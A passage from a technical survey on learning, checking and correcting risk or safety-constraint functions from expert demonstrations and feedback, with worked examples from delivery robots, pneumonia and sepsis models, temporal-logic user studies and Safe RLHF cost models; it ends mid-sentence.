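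In a simulated grid of 81 cells, the algorithm found limits of all three kinds from 100 demonstrations. It missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal, because an agent would hardly ever have made that move. A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings made in the empty room. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells that were free.

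Demonstrations give little evidence about the risk of places that people have no reason to visit. A delivery robot's operators never drive it off the edge of the loading dock, but no parcels go there either, so their recordings are weak evidence that the edge is dangerous. If a place is unmarked on the resulting risk map, it may be safe, or the operators may have had no reason to go there.

### From a list of limits to a neural network

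The step-by-step algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions, and it needs to know the transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 by training a neural network, ζ(s, a), to estimate whether an action is permitted in a state. Its output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as it can within the current limits.
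2. Run the policy and compare its trajectories with the experts'.
3. Adjust the network to raise ζ where the experts went and lower it where only the policy went.

An extra term in the training objective pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track, earning 3 points on each golden tile. Without limits, the agent stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert. With the learned limits, it matched the expert. The method also worked for two simulated walking robots, which had to stay out of a region behind their starting point even though walking backwards was easier for them.

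A simpler imitation method did equally well on these tasks, but it did worse when the researchers transferred the limits learned from a four-legged robot to a point-shaped robot and to a copy of the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. With the limits from Anwar and colleagues' method, both new robots reached expert level. With the imitation method's limits, they broke no rules, but the limits forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without limits. The researchers had to retrain the network on position alone for the point-shaped robot, which has no counterpart to the rest of the four-legged robot's state.

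This procedure lets a partly trained policy take forbidden actions, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids such trials by using the safe recordings to train a model of how the system moves, then slightly changing the expert's actions inside that model. If a changed sequence has a higher predicted reward than the expert's own, it must break the limit somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The predicted reward includes an estimate of the reward the agent could still collect afterwards, so a change that gains a little now but leaves the agent in a bad position doesn't count as an improvement.

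On five simulated robot tasks, this approach produced 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than the main earlier method for fixed data, which also had access to 200,000 recorded steps from policies that might break the limits. On one task, violating steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000-step run, while the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

The argument assumes that the expert always acts optimally. If a driver is merely hesitant, the algorithm will treat many safe improvements as forbidden. A related test by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that estimates are less accurate when behaviour is further from optimal. They assumed that the limit was a barrier at an unknown position and estimated the position from a single recording. The true position was −3 for both robots. The estimate was −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for the other, whose recording fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less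 well.

### Why the variety of tasks matters

More recordings of the same task do little to correct limits that forbid too much. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recordings of different tasks that share one limit. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up.

They set up the problem as a game between a policy and a constraint. For a single task with reward *r*, the game is

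max over c and λ, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where J(π, f) is the expected total of *f* under policy π, π_E is the expert's policy, *c* is the candidate cost and λ is its weight. The policy π seeks reward while respecting the candidate limit. The constraint side then picks the cost that penalises this policy most heavily in comparison with the expert. After enough rounds, some candidate limit yields a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe under the true limit.

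When there are several tasks, each has its own policy, and all the policies must respect the same *c*. A place that looks forbidden because nobody crosses it on the way to the sink may be on the normal route to the toaster.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze with ten goals. The simulated robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty. A network trained on a single goal predicted walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed, as did taking the highest output. One network trained on all ten goals together approximately recovered the real walls.

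Kim and colleagues show that recovering a limit exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must give up reward because of the limit, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. A small site with 100 positions and four possible moves at each would need 400 such experts. They consider exact recovery too strict a goal and offer a weaker guarantee. If tasks arrive at random and the algorithm has seen enough of them, the learned limit will, on average, produce policies about as safe and as rewarding as the experts'. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many tasks.

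Someone collecting data for the delivery robot should therefore prefer ten runs to each of ten addresses over a hundred runs to one shop.

### Learned limits mark inevitable failure

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an algorithm with perfect recordings of experts, making no errors, learns a limit that covers more than the thing the experts were avoiding, such as a tree. The limit includes the failure set, which is the states in which the harm has already happened, and also the states from which the driver can no longer avoid a crash. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube, and they include states from which the worst possible gust or skid would make failure unavoidable.

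The proof begins with a lemma about two drivers. One wants never to hit a tree, and the other wants never to enter a state from which hitting it is inevitable. A driver who never hits the tree has never entered such a state, since a crash would have followed. A driver who avoids all such states never hits the tree either, because hitting the tree is one of them. The two rules therefore permit the same policies and have the same best policy, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the driver had in mind.

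The theorem then shows which of the two sets the algorithm returns. It compares the expert with a policy that has no limits and visits every state at least occasionally. The best classifier gives each state the score

c(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert's behaviour is varied enough to cover every state from which failure is still avoidable, the infinite scores mark the dead-ends and the failure set, and nothing else. Real recordings have gaps, and the algorithm may mark those too. Using many tasks fills some of them. Fatemi and colleagues needed labelled deaths to find dead-ends in hospital records, whereas this result needs only safe runs, but it asks much more of their coverage.

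To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car driving around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and heading quickly, and a sluggish version had about half as much control. They trained experts on about 200 start-goal pairs, ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on the experts' recorded trajectories, and separately calculated the true dead ends on a grid of eight million states. The learned limits resembled the calculated dead ends for both cars and were larger for the sluggish one. The agile car could escape from almost anywhere, so its limit nearly coincided with the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile robots, which may be why their results looked like the failure set.

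A car that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m, while one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. A limit learned from demonstrations in the car with weaker brakes forbids being less than 40 m from a wall at this speed. Applied to the other car, the same limit rules out 15 m of road that the car could use.

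Applying a limit learned from the stronger car to the weaker one can be dangerous. The limit allows the weaker car to be 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, when a crash is already certain. Whether this causes harm depends on how engineers use the limit. A planner that looks ahead using the weaker car's brakes will calculate that the car must start braking at 40 m, but a filter that checks only the present state will still allow 30 m.

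Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a limit from each, and keeping only the states that every limit forbids. For the two cars at 20 m/s, this overlap extends 25 m from the wall, which is the stronger car's stopping distance. The overlap approaches the wall only if one of the vehicles can stop almost instantly. They also suggest learning the limit from features that do not depend on the vehicle. For braking, this could be the gap divided by the stopping distance. The limit is then 1 for both cars, but somebody has to know in advance that this ratio matters.

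A map of dead-ends is still useful because it shows trouble while there is time to act. But a domain expert who expects to see obstacles will think the map is wrong unless told which vehicle the recordings came from.

### Telling a limit from a preference

People may avoid a route because it is forbidden or because they dislike it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most algorithms handle this by assuming the reward is known.

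In the three-route example, the recordings barely distinguish a ban from a dislike. Suppose β is 1 and the first route is permitted, but the drivers value it 5 points less than the engineer's reward assumes. They will then take it in only 0.7% of runs, so twenty recordings in which no driver takes it are 87% as likely under this explanation as under an outright ban. But if a new task adds 10 points to the reward for the first route, drivers who merely dislike it will take it 99% of the time, while drivers who obey a ban will still avoid it.

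Assuming a known reward shifts this problem to specifying the reward correctly. If the engineer's reward leaves out a toll and drivers avoid the toll road to save money, the algorithm will attribute their choice to risk and mark the road as dangerous.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) question whether the distinction matters to the algorithm in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In Kim and colleagues' game, the cost *c* is always multiplied by its weight λ. If the network can represent any positive multiple of a cost, it can learn the product λc directly, without a separate search for λ. This reduces the nested levels of optimisation from three to two. If the rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, constraint inference becomes a special case of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In simulated robot tasks, the simpler version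 performed at least as well as earlier methods.

This equivalence holds for the task that produced the demonstrations but can fail on a new one. A penalty of 5 points can work like a ban in the original task and still be too small when a new task offers 10 points for violating the constraint. Kim and colleagues keep λ separate and adjust it for each task until the policy stays within the limit. An engineer who wants to reuse a learned risk function should therefore store the cost and its threshold, rather than a reward with the penalty already subtracted.

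Another solution does not use the reward. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and others that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allows the agent only mixtures of the experts' behaviours. This avoids having to guess what the experts wanted, but the agent may perform very poorly on a new task.

### What to ask of the expert

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task, and people cannot easily demonstrate a task for a robot whose body is very different from theirs. Judging the robot's own behaviour is often easier. The amount of work depends on what the expert has to judge. For a batch of 100 runs with 200 steps each, the expert makes 100 judgements if they label each run and 20,000 if they label each step.

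| What the expert does | Judgements needed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every step | 20,000 | Little, if the labels are right |
| Labels segments of 20 steps | 1,000 | Which of the 20 steps was dangerous |
| Labels whole runs | 100 | Which of the 200 steps was dangerous |
| Stops a run when it looks dangerous | 100 at most, but somebody must watch throughout | How long before the stop the danger began |
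| Picks out runs that nobody should repeat | One for each bad run found | Which steps were dangerous, and whether the other runs were safe |

In RLSF, a method by Chirra and colleagues, the evaluator labels whole runs or segments, marking a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. In theory, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, but this product is too small to train on in practice. For example, if a network gives each step of a 200-step run a 95% chance of being safe, the whole run has about a 0.004% chance.

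RLSF therefore copies the label of each segment to all of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe becomes

p = g / (g + b),

where *g* and *b* are how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF treats a step as dangerous if *p* is below one half. A truly dangerous step never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0. A harmless step can still get a bad score because of what happens around it. Suppose that the delivery robot passes a gate in every run, and that 60% of its runs are unsafe because of something it does later on the ramp. The gate then has *p* = 0.4, and RLSF marks it as dangerous. Shorter segments that separate the gate from the ramp would correct this, but they need more labels.

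These errors are all on the cautious side. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with accurate feedback covering every state, a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. However, this caution reduces the reward. In one task they recovered some of the lost reward by raising the permitted cost, but the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is too large.

RLSF also reduces the number of questions by showing the evaluator only those runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In a comparison of ways to choose runs, this method made about 1,950 queries and produced better results than the alternatives, which were allowed 2,000. At ten seconds per query, 1,950 queries would take more than five hours. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached about 80% of the reward from the best run of an algorithm that was given the true cost.

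The evaluator in all these experiments was a script with access to the true cost, so the results don't show how well the method works with feedback from tired or inconsistent people. The driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles also needed a label for every step. Early driving policies were so unsafe that every longer segment would have been marked unsafe.

The learned cost transferred fairly well between robots. Chirra and colleagues trained it on a point-shaped robot and reused it for a four-legged one, which earned 2.00 points in one task and 1.20 in another, compared with 2.69 and 1.45 under the true cost. This fits the result on inevitable failure, because the evaluator marks harm when it happens, which depends less on how quickly the robot can turn or stop. The researchers had also removed the robot's own speed and acceleration from the inputs.

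*TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) starts from equally sparse feedback, one label for each trajectory. Its model estimates how much each step contributed to that label instead of copying the label to every step.

A stop signal gives more information about timing. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block disastrous actions, then trained a network to do the blocking. The network prevented every disaster when the disasters were easy to recognise, but only some in a more complicated game.

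People often press the button late, so the dangerous step may come well before the stop. Cost redistribution, a method published in August 2026, spreads the penalty for a stop over the earlier steps. It reduced violations roughly fivefold, but its inventors warn that it learns association, not cause. For example, if a red van usually stands beside the icy ramp, it will be present before many stops and may receive part of the penalty. The robot could then avoid red vans and drive onto the ramp whenever the van is away. A site manager would notice this error at once if the van appeared on the map, but probably not from a table of violation rates.

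*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) requires even less from the expert, who supplies examples of runs that the agent should not imitate, known as non-preferred trajectories. The algorithm assumes that each of these runs contains some risky steps and looks for what sets them apart from the rest of the data. OSIL, a related method, also infers safety from non-preferred trajectories. Companies often already have such examples in the form of incident reports and customer complaints. But an expert may reject a run because it was slow or clumsy, and the learned cost will then measure poor quality as well as danger.

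All of these methods require bad behaviour to occur somewhere, if only in a simulator. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead train a model of the environment, use it to generate imaginary behaviour that would be informative to judge, and ask the user to judge it before the agent acts. They tested this with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. Zhang and colleagues also use imaginary trajectories, but they infer which ones are forbidden from the expert's choices, whereas Reddy and colleagues ask a person. Asking a person protects against a wrong assumption about the expert's motives, but it doesn't help with hazards that the model cannot generate, such as ice when all the training data came from summer.

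### Cost models for language models

An answer from a language model can be both helpful and harmful, as when it gives clear instructions for something dangerous. If people rate answers with a single preference score, the training data doesn't show how they weighed helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge the two separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements.

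The cost model learns to score answers from pairs in which raters judged one answer more harmful than the other, using the same formula that Li, Zhong and colleagues used for pairs of driving moments. Comparisons alone would leave the scores without a zero point, because costs of 3 and 1 give the same ranking as costs of −1 and −3. Raters therefore also mark each answer as harmful or harmless, and training pushes the score above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. This gives meaning to a limit such as "the average cost must not exceed zero".

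The researchers then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible within such a limit. They started from a small model called Alpaca-7B, and after three rounds the proportion of harmful answers to their test prompts had fallen from about 53% to about 2.5%.

Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets the limit. Setting negative costs to zero before averaging would prevent this, because the average would then be 0.5.

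Scoring one answer at a time is also too narrow for agents that browse the web or run commands. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing the first and then the second can leak the file. A cost model that receives only the latest action cannot distinguish a routine email from a leak. It needs the history, or at least a record of what the agent has read, for the same reason that the controller in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank needed its past actions.

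## Putting the function in a form an expert can check and correct

Many of the methods above produce a neural network, which nobody can check by reading its weights. To get corrections from a site manager or a physician, an engineer has to present the risk function in a readable form. Every such form leaves something out, and experts can't correct the errors this hides.

### What each form shows

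The simplest form is a single curve that shows how the score changes with one quantity, averaged over everything else. Di Castro and colleagues fitted a bump-shaped curve of this kind to gambling results.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights. If *p* is the probability of harm, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k),

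where each *x* is a feature such as age or slope, each *f* is a curve fitted to data, and β₀ is a constant. The left-hand side is called the log odds. An expert can inspect every curve, but the same step on a curve changes the probability by different amounts for different people. A rise of 0.9 takes a patient from a risk of 5% to about 11%, and another from 30% to about 51%.

A plain sum also cannot represent interactions, where two features together raise the risk by more than their separate effects combined. Suppose the delivery robot falls in 0.1% of runs on flat dry ground, 0.2% on flat frosty ground and 1% on dry slopes. An additive model that matches these three figures must give a frosty slope a risk of about 2%, even if the true figure is 20%. The curves for slope and frost would both look reasonable, so the site manager would have no reason to object.

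Engineers can add a term for a pair of features and draw it as a heatmap, but a model with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs, far more than anyone will look through.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the slope is above ten degrees and then whether there is frost, and assigns a risk to each final branch. It can therefore treat a frosty slope as a separate case. But the risk jumps at every cut-off, and the effect of frost may be spread over a dozen branches, so it is hard to see whether frost ever lowers the assigned risk.

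Temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The formula G(frost → not ramp) forbids the ramp whenever there is frost. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits, so a rule can require a distance of more than one metre throughout the first ten seconds. These formulas express timing well, but the reader has to work out which plans they permit, and nothing in them shows when a rule is missing.

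A site manager will probably find a map of risk over space easiest to read, because they can compare it with the site. The map shows how two coordinates together affect risk, but it leaves out speed, load and weather unless the engineer draws a separate map for each condition.

| Form | What the manager would see of a frosty ramp |
|---|---|
| Single curve of risk against slope | One value for all weathers |
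| Additive model without pairs | Separate effects of slope and frost, with no sign that they are worse together |
| Decision tree | A branch of its own, if the log has enough frosty runs |
| Temporal-logic formula | A ban, or no mention at all |
| Map | A dark patch, if there is a separate map for frost |

### Editing curves with GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a program for reshaping the curves of an additive model with a mouse. They tried it on a model fitted to data on 14,199 patients to predict death from pneumonia. On a video call, a machine-learning researcher made each edit after discussing it with a physician and two other researchers.

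The curve for age rises from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, but two parts looked wrong to the physicians. The predicted probability of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. After 100, the risk drops to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop might come from a few unusual patients, or people who live that long may really be hardier. Without good evidence that they are hardier, the physicians did not want the very old to be denied care because of the model.

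To edit a curve, the user selects part of it and clicks a tool. The researcher used one tool to draw a straight line from 81 to 87, which removed the jump, and another to give everyone over 100 the same score as slightly younger patients. Other tools set an effect to zero or make a section rise steadily while changing it as little as possible.

After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy on a sample of patients, in this case 5,000 from the training data. The edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. The program can also calculate accuracy for the affected patients alone, which makes errors in a small group easier to notice. This edit affected 28 patients, and the model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors than before, or 7% of the group.

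Another panel lists the features that distinguish the affected patients from the rest. Sex was near the top, because women live longer, so the edit mainly changes women's scores. The program also saves every version with a note where the user can explain the edit, and requires the user to confirm all edits before saving the final model.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the program, reports that two standard methods that produce less readable models, XGBoost and random forests, learned the same faulty drop after 100 from these data. Their AUCs were 0.850 and 0.845, compared with 0.853 for the additive model, so the readable model was no worse at ranking patients.

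In a second case, a physician edited a model that used records of 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis. Its temperature curve dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were delaying treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so the physician flattened the dip.

The physician also made the risk rise steadily with breathing rates above normal, but decided against a straight line because it would have erased a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. An engineer without medical training would probably have chosen the straight line because it looks tidier.

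The edit to blood pressure is more debatable. Very low readings were rare, and most were probably measurement errors. The model gave them a lower risk than moderately low ones. The physician raised their score, knowing that this could cause false alarms, because missing a case of sepsis is worse. That may be right for a hospital ward, but it mixes a judgement about which error is worse into an estimate of probability. It would be clearer to leave the estimate alone and set a lower alarm threshold for suspicious readings.

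Wang and colleagues planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital but had not yet measured any effect on patients. Their user study involved seven data scientists who already used additive models at work, not clinicians. Each spent about an hour with a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they gave the program average ratings of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. The study did not test whether their edits improved the model.

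The participants also disagreed about what to edit. Applicants with almost no debt had slightly worse scores than those with a little debt, and five of the seven participants thought this made sense because people who have never borrowed have less experience with credit. Two of these five raised the score anyway. One wanted the curve to move in only one direction, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth would have asked a finance expert first. They all understood the curve but disagreed about what the model should do.

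### When the asthma edit is right

The pneumonia model also predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because these patients receive earlier and more intensive care. If so, the model describes real outcomes correctly, and whether to change it depends on how the hospital will use it.

Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die under standard care, and 15% of patients with asthma would die under the same care. Patients with asthma now receive intensive care, and only 5% of them die. The hospital should use the 5% to forecast next month's deaths, because the care will stay the same, but it needs the 15% to decide who gets intensive care. If it used the 5% for that decision, it would move patients with asthma to standard care and their death rate would triple.

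The team deleted the effect of asthma, which gives these patients an average risk, about 10% in this example. That is better than 5% but still too low. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk may be above average and that finding out would take further experiments. The records can't show the true risk if nearly every patient with asthma received the extra care.

Deleting one effect also leaves the effects of related features unchanged. If the records list inhalers, the model may also predict a lower risk for patients who use them. Removing the asthma column and refitting the model could make this worse, because more of the pattern would be attributed to inhalers. A physician who corrects the asthma effect should therefore also check which other features identify the same patients.

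Accuracy on past patients cannot show whether the edit is right, because the corrected model will predict too many deaths among patients with asthma, who received better care. But an expert could defend any edit that lowers accuracy the same way. This defense is convincing only if the expert can name what prevented the harm and someone can check it, for instance by comparing how quickly patients with and without asthma were treated.

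### Whether people can check a formula

Researchers often describe temporal-logic rules as easy to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults. Each participant saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of STL rules for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could follow the rules. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

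Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to approve what they saw. They usually judged valid specifications correctly, but when the rules allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, this habit would lead an expert to approve a function that permits accidents.

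Some cases showed the rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the only problem. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems, were somewhat more accurate. However, the 13 who knew the field well were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong.

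A site manager might do better than this in a familiar workplace, since the game was new to everyone. But the game was also simple, with short rules and opposing players that never moved.

Writing formulas is harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on a logic course and researchers experienced in linear temporal logic (LTL) to translate English into formulas and formulas into English.

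| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong when translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the delivery robot, the rule "frost → not ramp" without the "always" operator G applies only to the first moment of a run, so the robot could use the ramp a minute later. With error rates like these, an expert should describe the correction in words and let an engineer write the formula. Since the researchers also made mistakes, the engineer should then show the expert some runs that the new formula permits and some that it forbids.

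In another part of the study, participants judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although violations were again harder to recognise than matches. The comparison is imperfect because Greenman's participants had all studied LTL and chose between two answers instead of three. Still, judging one run is plausibly easier than judging every run a rule permits.

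Training has not yet solved the problem. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to improve people's checking, but according to its subtitle the logic remains tricky "even when showing your work". *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer game in which players must read temporal-logic formulas to cast spells, but it does not measure what players learn.

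Researchers are also working on better displays. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that explanations generated by a language model may not be enough for non-experts, and recommends drawing each formula as a timeline. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) tested new diagrams on people with experience in computer science. One participant called the standard display the least effective because its layout was too complex.

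In the user study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic successfully used a tool based on temporal logic to ask about an agent's behaviour. But some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and the end of a run. Safety rules are often constraints of this kind, so these users might accept a run that ends well after a dangerous detour.

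### Correcting behaviour instead of the function

An expert can also correct a risk function without seeing it. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people corrected a robot while it was moving. The robot used model predictive control: it repeatedly planned a short way ahead, carried out the first step and planned again. Its plans had to stay within a safety limit made up of several features with unknown weights. Each correction gave only a direction, such as "down", and the algorithm used it to rule out some of the possible weights.

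With a single unknown, each correction halves the range of possible values. Suppose the right distance from a wall is between 0 and 2 metres, and the robot starts by keeping 1 metre away. If the user pushes it further from the wall, the algorithm discards all values below 1 and tries 1.5. Five corrections narrow the range to about 6 centimetres. With many unknown weights, the algorithm tries a point near the centre of the remaining possibilities, and each correction rules out some of them. The algorithm can also detect when the chosen features cannot express the limit the user has in mind.

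Fifteen people used this method to teach a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of attempts at each task, with about 16 corrections per success. With a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84% of attempts and needed about seven corrections.

The drone's targets were all above the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and people kept correcting it there. The learned limit matched the top edge but not the bottom, and Xie and colleagues expect a drone sent to a lower target to fail. Demonstrations leave the same kind of gap. Mistaken corrections were the main cause of failed attempts. In the guessing game, a single push in the wrong direction permanently discards the right answer.

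Good behaviour in a test also doesn't prove that the function is right. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), people taught a robot to set a table. The robot made no mistakes in the test runs, but its learned formulas had a median similarity of only 0.83 to the correct ones.

People can also act out what they consider too close. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person moving an arm around a stationary robot holding a cup of coffee. The algorithm learns a function that is positive for safe positions and negative for nearly dangerous ones. Nobody has to be hurt to provide the negative examples, and each user can choose a different distance. However, people can only act out dangers they have thought of.

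Ordinary video requires even less from the expert. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, produce a map that scores every point in a camera image by how risky it would be to bring a particular object there. The basic safety score for two objects at distance *d* is

P(distance < d | safe) × P(safe).

The first factor measures how often a person brought such objects closer together than *d*, based on seven short videos of one person carefully moving objects around other objects. The second comes from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and gave a reason for each rating. Suppose a person carrying a cup spends 10% of the time within 20 centimetres of a laptop, and the rating for that pair gives a 0.5 probability of safety. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.05 at 20 centimetres. A low score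 means high risk.

An expert can correct this function by changing a rating or adding a rule, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. Checking every rating is unrealistic, since 60,000 pairs at five seconds each would take 83 hours. Like the driving score learned from comparisons, these ratings can only rank risks.

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings by asking 17 people to rank five videos of a moving cup in each of two scenes. The risk map ranked the same videos safest and most dangerous as the participants did in both scenes, which is a good result but only four comparisons. In a larger test, 14 people rated robot movements from 16 experiments. Movements planned with the risk map received the top rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for movements a person steered by remote control. The ratings measure how safe the movements looked, and the researchers did not count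 accidents.

### A review procedure

These results suggest that experts should spend most of a review judging concrete cases. No study seems to have tested the following steps together, but each addresses a weakness described above.

1. Ask the expert to rank concrete cases before seeing any scores. An expert who sees the scores first may simply approve them, as Siu's participants tended to do. This is also the time to ask how many deliveries per fall would make the ramp worth using.
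2. Plant known errors in a copy of the function, and tell the expert that it contains some. If the expert finds six of eight planted errors and nine real ones, a rough estimate is that there are twelve real errors in total. With only eight planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%, and the estimate assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. The engineer must remove the planted errors afterwards.
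3. Show pairs of trajectories that differ in one respect, such as frost, and then repeat the comparison with a heavier load. If the expert thinks frost matters much more with a heavy load, the function needs a term for that interaction.
4. Record the reason for each edit. The note should state whether the expert is correcting bad data, describing what would happen under different care, or choosing to accept more false alarms, because each reason needs different evidence.
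5. Re-score held-out data after each edit, and check the affected cases separately. As the edit for patients over 100 showed, overall accuracy barely changes when an edit affects few people. The engineer should also check calibration again.

Suppose an engineer has fitted an additive model to the delivery robot's runs on the ramp. The site manager ranks four kinds of run from 1 (most dangerous) to 4 before seeing the learned scores.

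| Run on the ramp | Manager's rank | Learned risk of a fall | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, light load | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| Dry, heavy load | 3 | 4% | 4% |
| Frost, light load | 2 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Frost, heavy load | 1 | 2% | 30% |

The manager agrees with the model's higher risk for heavy loads in both kinds of weather, but disagrees with how it treats frost. When the engineer asks why, the manager explains that on frosty mornings a porter walks beside the robot and steadies it. As with asthma, the recorded risk is low because of extra care. The company wants to stop sending the porter, so it needs the risk without one. The manager estimates this risk at 10% and 30%, and the engineer records these figures as estimates, together with the reason.

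The engineer has also planted one error in the speed curve and another in the tyre-wear curve. The manager finds the first but misses the second, so a mechanic should check the tyre-wear curve.

The held-out data contain 800 dry runs, half of them with heavy loads. The model predicts 20 falls in these runs, both before and after the edit, and there were 21. The data also contain 200 frosty runs, again half with heavy loads, in which the robot fell twice. The original scores predict 2.5 falls in the frosty runs, and the corrected scores predict 40. Because the porter was present in all 200, the low number of falls doesn't count against the correction, but it doesn't support the manager's figures either.

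To test those figures, the company needs to run the robot in frost without the porter, with sandbags as the load and the ramp closed to people. If the robot completes ten heavy runs without falling, the 30% estimate is probably too high, because a robot with that risk would do so only about 3% of the time.

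## Using the corrected function in planning and reinforcement learning

Once the site manager has checked and corrected the risk function, the delivery company can use it as a limit that every policy must respect, as a penalty subtracted from the return, or as a filter that discards risky plans before the robot carries them out. These uses differ in how strictly they enforce the threshold and in what happens when the function is wrong.

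### Limits and penalties

Di Castro and colleagues start from a limit:

maximise J(x) subject to R(x) ≤ D,

where J(x) is the expected return from the starting state, R(x) is the risk and D is the threshold. A site manager can understand this rule easily, but a computer may struggle with it. Di Castro and colleagues cite a proof that the problem can be NP-hard if the limit applies to the variance of the return, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

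They therefore replace the limit with a penalty and maximise

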